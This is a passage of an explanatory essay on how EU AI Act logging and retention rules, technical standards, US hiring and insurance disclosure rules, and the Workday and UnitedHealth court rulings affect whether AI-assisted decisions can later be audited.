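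Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must cover events that help people notice when the system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, follow its performance after it goes on sale, and monitor its daily operation. For most systems, the article doesn't list specific events. The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law.

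The exception is remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition. Its logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. An auditor could use them to look for false matches. But the logs don't have to include searches that found nobody, so a log could meet the minimum and still be useless for finding culprits the software missed.

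Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as a data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the full text of the article on deployers.

Six months is too short for many of the errors described so far. Suppose a woman gets the all-clear after a breast scan in January, and doctors find a cancer the following winter. If the hospital deleted the log in August, an auditor can't use it to see what the software showed. A regulator could argue that six months doesn't suit the purpose of a screening system, since interval cancers take up to two years to appear, but the Act doesn't settle the point. The hospital may also have put the software's result in the woman's medical file, where other rules apply.

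Article 18 sets a much longer period of ten years, but it covers documents about the system rather than about decisions. The provider must keep the technical documentation, its quality management documents and its declaration that the system complies with the law. The list doesn't include a working copy of the model, so an auditor may be able to read how the system was designed but not run it. The ten years start when the system goes on the market. If a hospital uses it for a decision nine years later, the provider can discard the documentation a year after that decision.

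### What a log can leave out

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence and authority. But neither article requires anyone to record what an overseer thought before seeing the output, or whether she agreed with it. Even for face recognition, the only information Article 12 requires about the people who verified a match is their identity.

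The articles on logs don't require anyone to link a decision to its outcome either. Suppose an employer's log shows that the software scored an application 41 out of 100 at 10:02, that no error occurred, and that a recruiter closed the application at 10:03. This log could well satisfy Articles 12 and 26, but it doesn't show whether the recruiter read the application, whether she would have rejected it without the score, or whether the applicant could have done the job.

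*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading. It points out that many serious failures come from how people and AI systems work together, for example when it is unclear who is responsible for checking what. A log of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors would miss these failures, so the paper considers it insufficient under Article 12. It proposes also recording when authority passed between human and system, when somebody exercised oversight, how people resolved misunderstandings, and who was responsible for the final decision.

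This is a plausible reading, because the log is partly meant for monitoring how a system operates, which depends on its users. But regulators can't enforce Article 12 yet, so nobody knows whether they will accept it. The proposed record would still lack the later outcome.

A provider's duty to monitor its product after sale might fill part of the gap. A provider that wants to know how well its chest-pain adviser performs has good reason to ask hospitals which patients later had heart attacks. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by September 2, 2027. If the template covered outcomes, it could help retrospective audits more than the logging articles do.

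### What the technical standards add

Two standards are meant to turn Article 12 into practical instructions. prEN 18229-1 is a European draft intended as a harmonised standard, so a company that follows it could presume compliance with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. It refers to the second, ISO/IEC 24970, the international logging standard whose draft came up in the previous section.

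According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by a German engineering association, the European draft covers how to choose which events to log and what to tell deployers about them. The international draft describes the log entries in more detail. When something fails, the log should show the error, its severity, any further attempts, and whether the system alerted a user or passed the problem on. The log should also identify users where privacy rules permit.

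The international draft improves on the Act's wording by making human intervention one of the triggers for a log entry. A doctor's decision to overrule the AI would probably be logged. But a doctor who abandons a correct first judgement to follow wrong advice hasn't intervened, and her case may look the same in the log as one in which she agreed with the AI from the start. An auditor could therefore count the overrulings but not the cases in which wrong advice changed a correct judgement.

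The international draft doesn't set its own retention period. It recommends long-term storage only for logs that a law or regulation requires, which makes the Act's six-month period more important. Under the draft, organisations should decide who may read, change or delete a log, and outsiders may have access only if they have permission and can store the data securely.

Neither standard was clearly available in final form by early December 2026. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* records that voting on the international draft closed in February. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists a final draft, the last stage before publication. A German project entry already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but alongside a final draft of the European version. The other standard, prEN 18229-1, was still a draft when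 VDE described it in December 2025.

### Later dates and old systems

The logging duties have been postponed partly because the standards are late. Most of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, moved them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also cites delays in setting up national authorities as a reason. The regulation changed when Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 apply, but not their wording.

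Many systems may escape the duties for longer. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a company that sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can sell identical copies in 2029 without building in logs. Companies update software often, so how much this matters will depend on what counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if nobody has changed them.

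The European Commission can limit some of the AI Act's duties for medical AI where the EU's medical-device law already gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2, 2027 to specify which duties. It can limit those in Articles 12, 18 and 19, among others, but not the hospital's duty to keep logs under Article 26. That duty would make little sense if neither the AI Act nor device law required the product to produce a log.

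### American rules on hiring and insurance

California requires employers to keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The rule has applied since October 1, 2025, and is separate from the state's law on AI-drafted police reports.

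Four years gives a rejected applicant time to learn that software was involved, and the data may show whether it rejected older people or women more often. To find mistaken rejections, an auditor would still need a random check or evidence from later jobs.

Deleting the data can also harm the employer. *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), advice to employers from the law firm CDF Labor Law, warns that if adverse-impact data are missing, a plaintiff or an agency may be able to infer that the software disadvantaged a group. An employer that keeps no records may therefore be worse off than one whose records show mixed results, which partly answers the objection that careful record-keeping only creates evidence for lawsuits.

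A federal rule instead requires health insurers to publish summary figures. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, a related programme for children, and the Affordable Care Act plans sold through the federal marketplace. Insurers had to post their first figures, for 2025, by March 31, 2026. They must give the percentages of prior authorization requests they approved and denied, the percentage of appealed non-urgent denials they overturned, and their average and median response times. The rule excludes prescription drugs.

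The first figures show that large insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid managed care and 18% in the marketplace plans, according to KFF. In Medicare Advantage, denial rates ranged from 5% at Elevance to 17% at UnitedHealth. These percentages can't show whether UnitedHealth treats its patients worse.

One reason denial rates are hard to compare is that insurers require approval for different things. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. The first receives 4,000 requests and denies 5%, and the second receives 1,000 and denies 20%. Both deny 200 requests. In earlier Medicare Advantage data, KFF found that insurers with more requests per member tended to deny a smaller share of them. The new rule doesn't require insurers to publish the number of requests, so readers can't check for this pattern.

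An insurer can look worse after reducing the burden on patients. Some insurers exempt doctors whose requests they almost always approve. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and denies 100, or 10%. These doctors made 600 of the requests, and the insurer denied only 12 of them. If it exempts these doctors, it will deny 88 of the remaining 400 requests. Its published denial rate rises to 22%, although it now denies fewer requests.

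The totals also combine all kinds of treatment. An insurer could approve nearly every scan and refuse most nursing home stays without this showing in its overall rate. The rule also doesn't require insurers to give reasons for their decisions on appeal. KFF thinks the short response times, with a median of about one day for non-urgent requests, probably reflect the use of AI and other technology to some extent. But the required figures don't separate requests that software influenced from the rest, and they don't show how many denials were wrong.

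### Who may look at the records?

Under the AI Act, mostly the authorities can see the records. *Article 21*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to give a competent authority access to the logs the provider controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. The authority must keep what it learns confidential. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's text of Article 74, the authority can see the system's source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and if it has exhausted other tests and documents or found them insufficient.

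Bodies that enforce laws against discrimination can ask the market surveillance authority, which polices products, for documents they need. If the authority doesn't have them, it can request them from the provider or deployer. This could help in a hiring case, but if the request is made a year after the rejection, the logs may already have been deleted.

The EU's AI Office can prevent that by ordering a company to keep all the data needed to check compliance. But this power covers only the systems the office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. AI in medical devices falls outside the first group. The office supervises an organisation that merely uses a system only if that organisation belongs to the same corporate group as the provider, so the office usually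 couldn't order an independent employer to keep its logs.

When police use face recognition on recorded images, Article 26 also requires them to document each use in the police file and show that record to the authorities on request, apart from sensitive operational details. A European file on an arrest like Kimberlee Williams's should therefore show that software was involved, unlike the files on her in two Maryland counties.

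The person affected by a decision gets less information. If a stand-alone high-risk system helped make the decision, the deployer must tell her that she is subject to it. Article 26 doesn't entitle her to the log, though she may be able to request data about herself under data protection law. None of these articles gives independent researchers access to the logs.

### The Workday ruling

In the United States, people often get to see records only by suing. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* allege that Workday's software is more likely to reject applicants who are Black, disabled or over forty. To test this, they asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests and for data on people who had applied to the employers that use its software. On May 29, 2026, Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in California, refused both requests.

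Beeler held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, explain that a lawyer's order alone would not have made the tests privileged. Workday stated that its lawyers had selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs replied that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a fact sheet. Beeler disagreed because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed.

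In American lawsuits, a party has to hand over only what it possesses or controls. Workday's contracts stated that customers own their data, but allowed Workday to disclose it if a court ordered it to. Beeler found that this did not give Workday a legal right to obtain the data whenever it wanted, so the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled the applicant data.

The plaintiffs can still demand the data from the employers. Some employers that received such demands told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work it out together. Even if they do, collecting records from many employers will take longer than getting them from one company, and some employers may have kept less than others.

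The ruling doesn't show that Workday's software is fair, and it doesn't make every bias test secret. A company that tested its software to improve the product, or sent the results to a regulator, would have a weaker claim to privilege. Beeler also ordered Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce and documents related to its duties as a federal contractor. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so these records could show whether it knew that the tools might disadvantage some groups.

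Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay private. This has some merit, because a company that fears its own findings may decide not to test at all. But outsiders may then never see the tests most likely to reveal a problem. Keeping the company's tests private would do less harm if outsiders could easily get the raw data and run their own tests.

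The plaintiffs had also asked for data that identified applicants, but Beeler didn't have to rule on that request because they had admitted elsewhere that they didn't need names. Comparing how often software rejects older and younger people doesn't require names, but an auditor looking for mistaken rejections needs names or a coded identifier to find out how the applicants did in later jobs.

### The UnitedHealth ruling

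Plaintiffs got much more from UnitedHealth in the lawsuit that alleged a 90% error rate. On March 9, 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about nH Predict, the tool that estimates how long patients will need care. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the order also covers staff training, performance reviews and pay, expected savings, government investigations, and the company's internal AI review board.

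The judge ordered this much because the remaining claims depend on whether clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, as UnitedHealth had promised. A company's written policy might be that physicians decide, while its managers reward staff for following the software. The plaintiffs need evidence of both the policy and the rewards to show how decisions were actually made.

UnitedHealth argued that records from before July 2019 were irrelevant because it had not yet used nH Predict. The judge disagreed and allowed some requests to go back to January 2017. A US Senate report had found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company behind the tool. Older records could show what rules and incentives staff worked under before that change.

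This is a before-and-after comparison, and NaviHealth arrived together with its tool, so a rise in denials could have come from new managers or new targets as well as from the predictions. The internal documents may help to separate these explanations. A higher denial rate also doesn't show that more denials were wrong.

UnitedHealth also has to identify the medical directors and care coordinators who took part in denying care to 300 patients, and provide their contact details. The plaintiffs' lawyers could then ask what these people thought of the software's predictions. But if nobody wrote down their judgements at the time, they will have to answer from memories that are years old, like the eyewitnesses who testified at trial about how sure they had been at the lineup.

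The documents won't be public, so other patients and independent researchers can't use them for their own audits. The order also came more than two years after the lawsuit began in November 2023. A company required to keep its ordinary logs for only six months could have deleted most of them by then.

The two rulings are consistent because the companies had different roles. UnitedHealth was the insurer making the decisions, and its own subsidiary supplied the tool. Workday sold software to employers that owned the data and made the hiring decisions. A similar division arises under the AI Act, because providers and deployers have to keep only the logs under their control. Since both have this duty, a contract that moves the logs from one to the other should also move the responsibility for keeping them. It is less clear what happens if a third company, such as a cloud host, controls the logs.

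The table compares the rules. Organisations can store more than these rules require, but none of the rules makes them record a human's judgement from before the human sees the AI's advice.

| Rule | What to keep or publish | For how long | Who does it | Who may see it | Must anyone link it to later outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Automatic event logs | At least six months, unless another law provides otherwise | Provider and deployer, for logs they control | Authorities | No |
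| AI Act, Article 18 (same dates) | Technical documentation about the system | Ten years after it goes on the market | Provider | National authorities | No |
| AI Act, Article 26, on police face recognition in recorded images (from December 2027) | A note of each use in the police file | Article 26 sets no period | Police | Market surveillance and data protection authorities | No |
| California's employment rule (since October 2025) | Employment records, including automated-decision data | At least four years | Employers and other organisations the rule covers | Plaintiffs may get it by subpoena | No, and rejected applicants have no job performance to link |
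| US rule for health insurers (first figures due March 2026) | Approval and denial percentages, appeal results and response times | New figures every year | Insurers in the programmes it covers | Everyone | No, only the share of appealed denials that insurers overturned |
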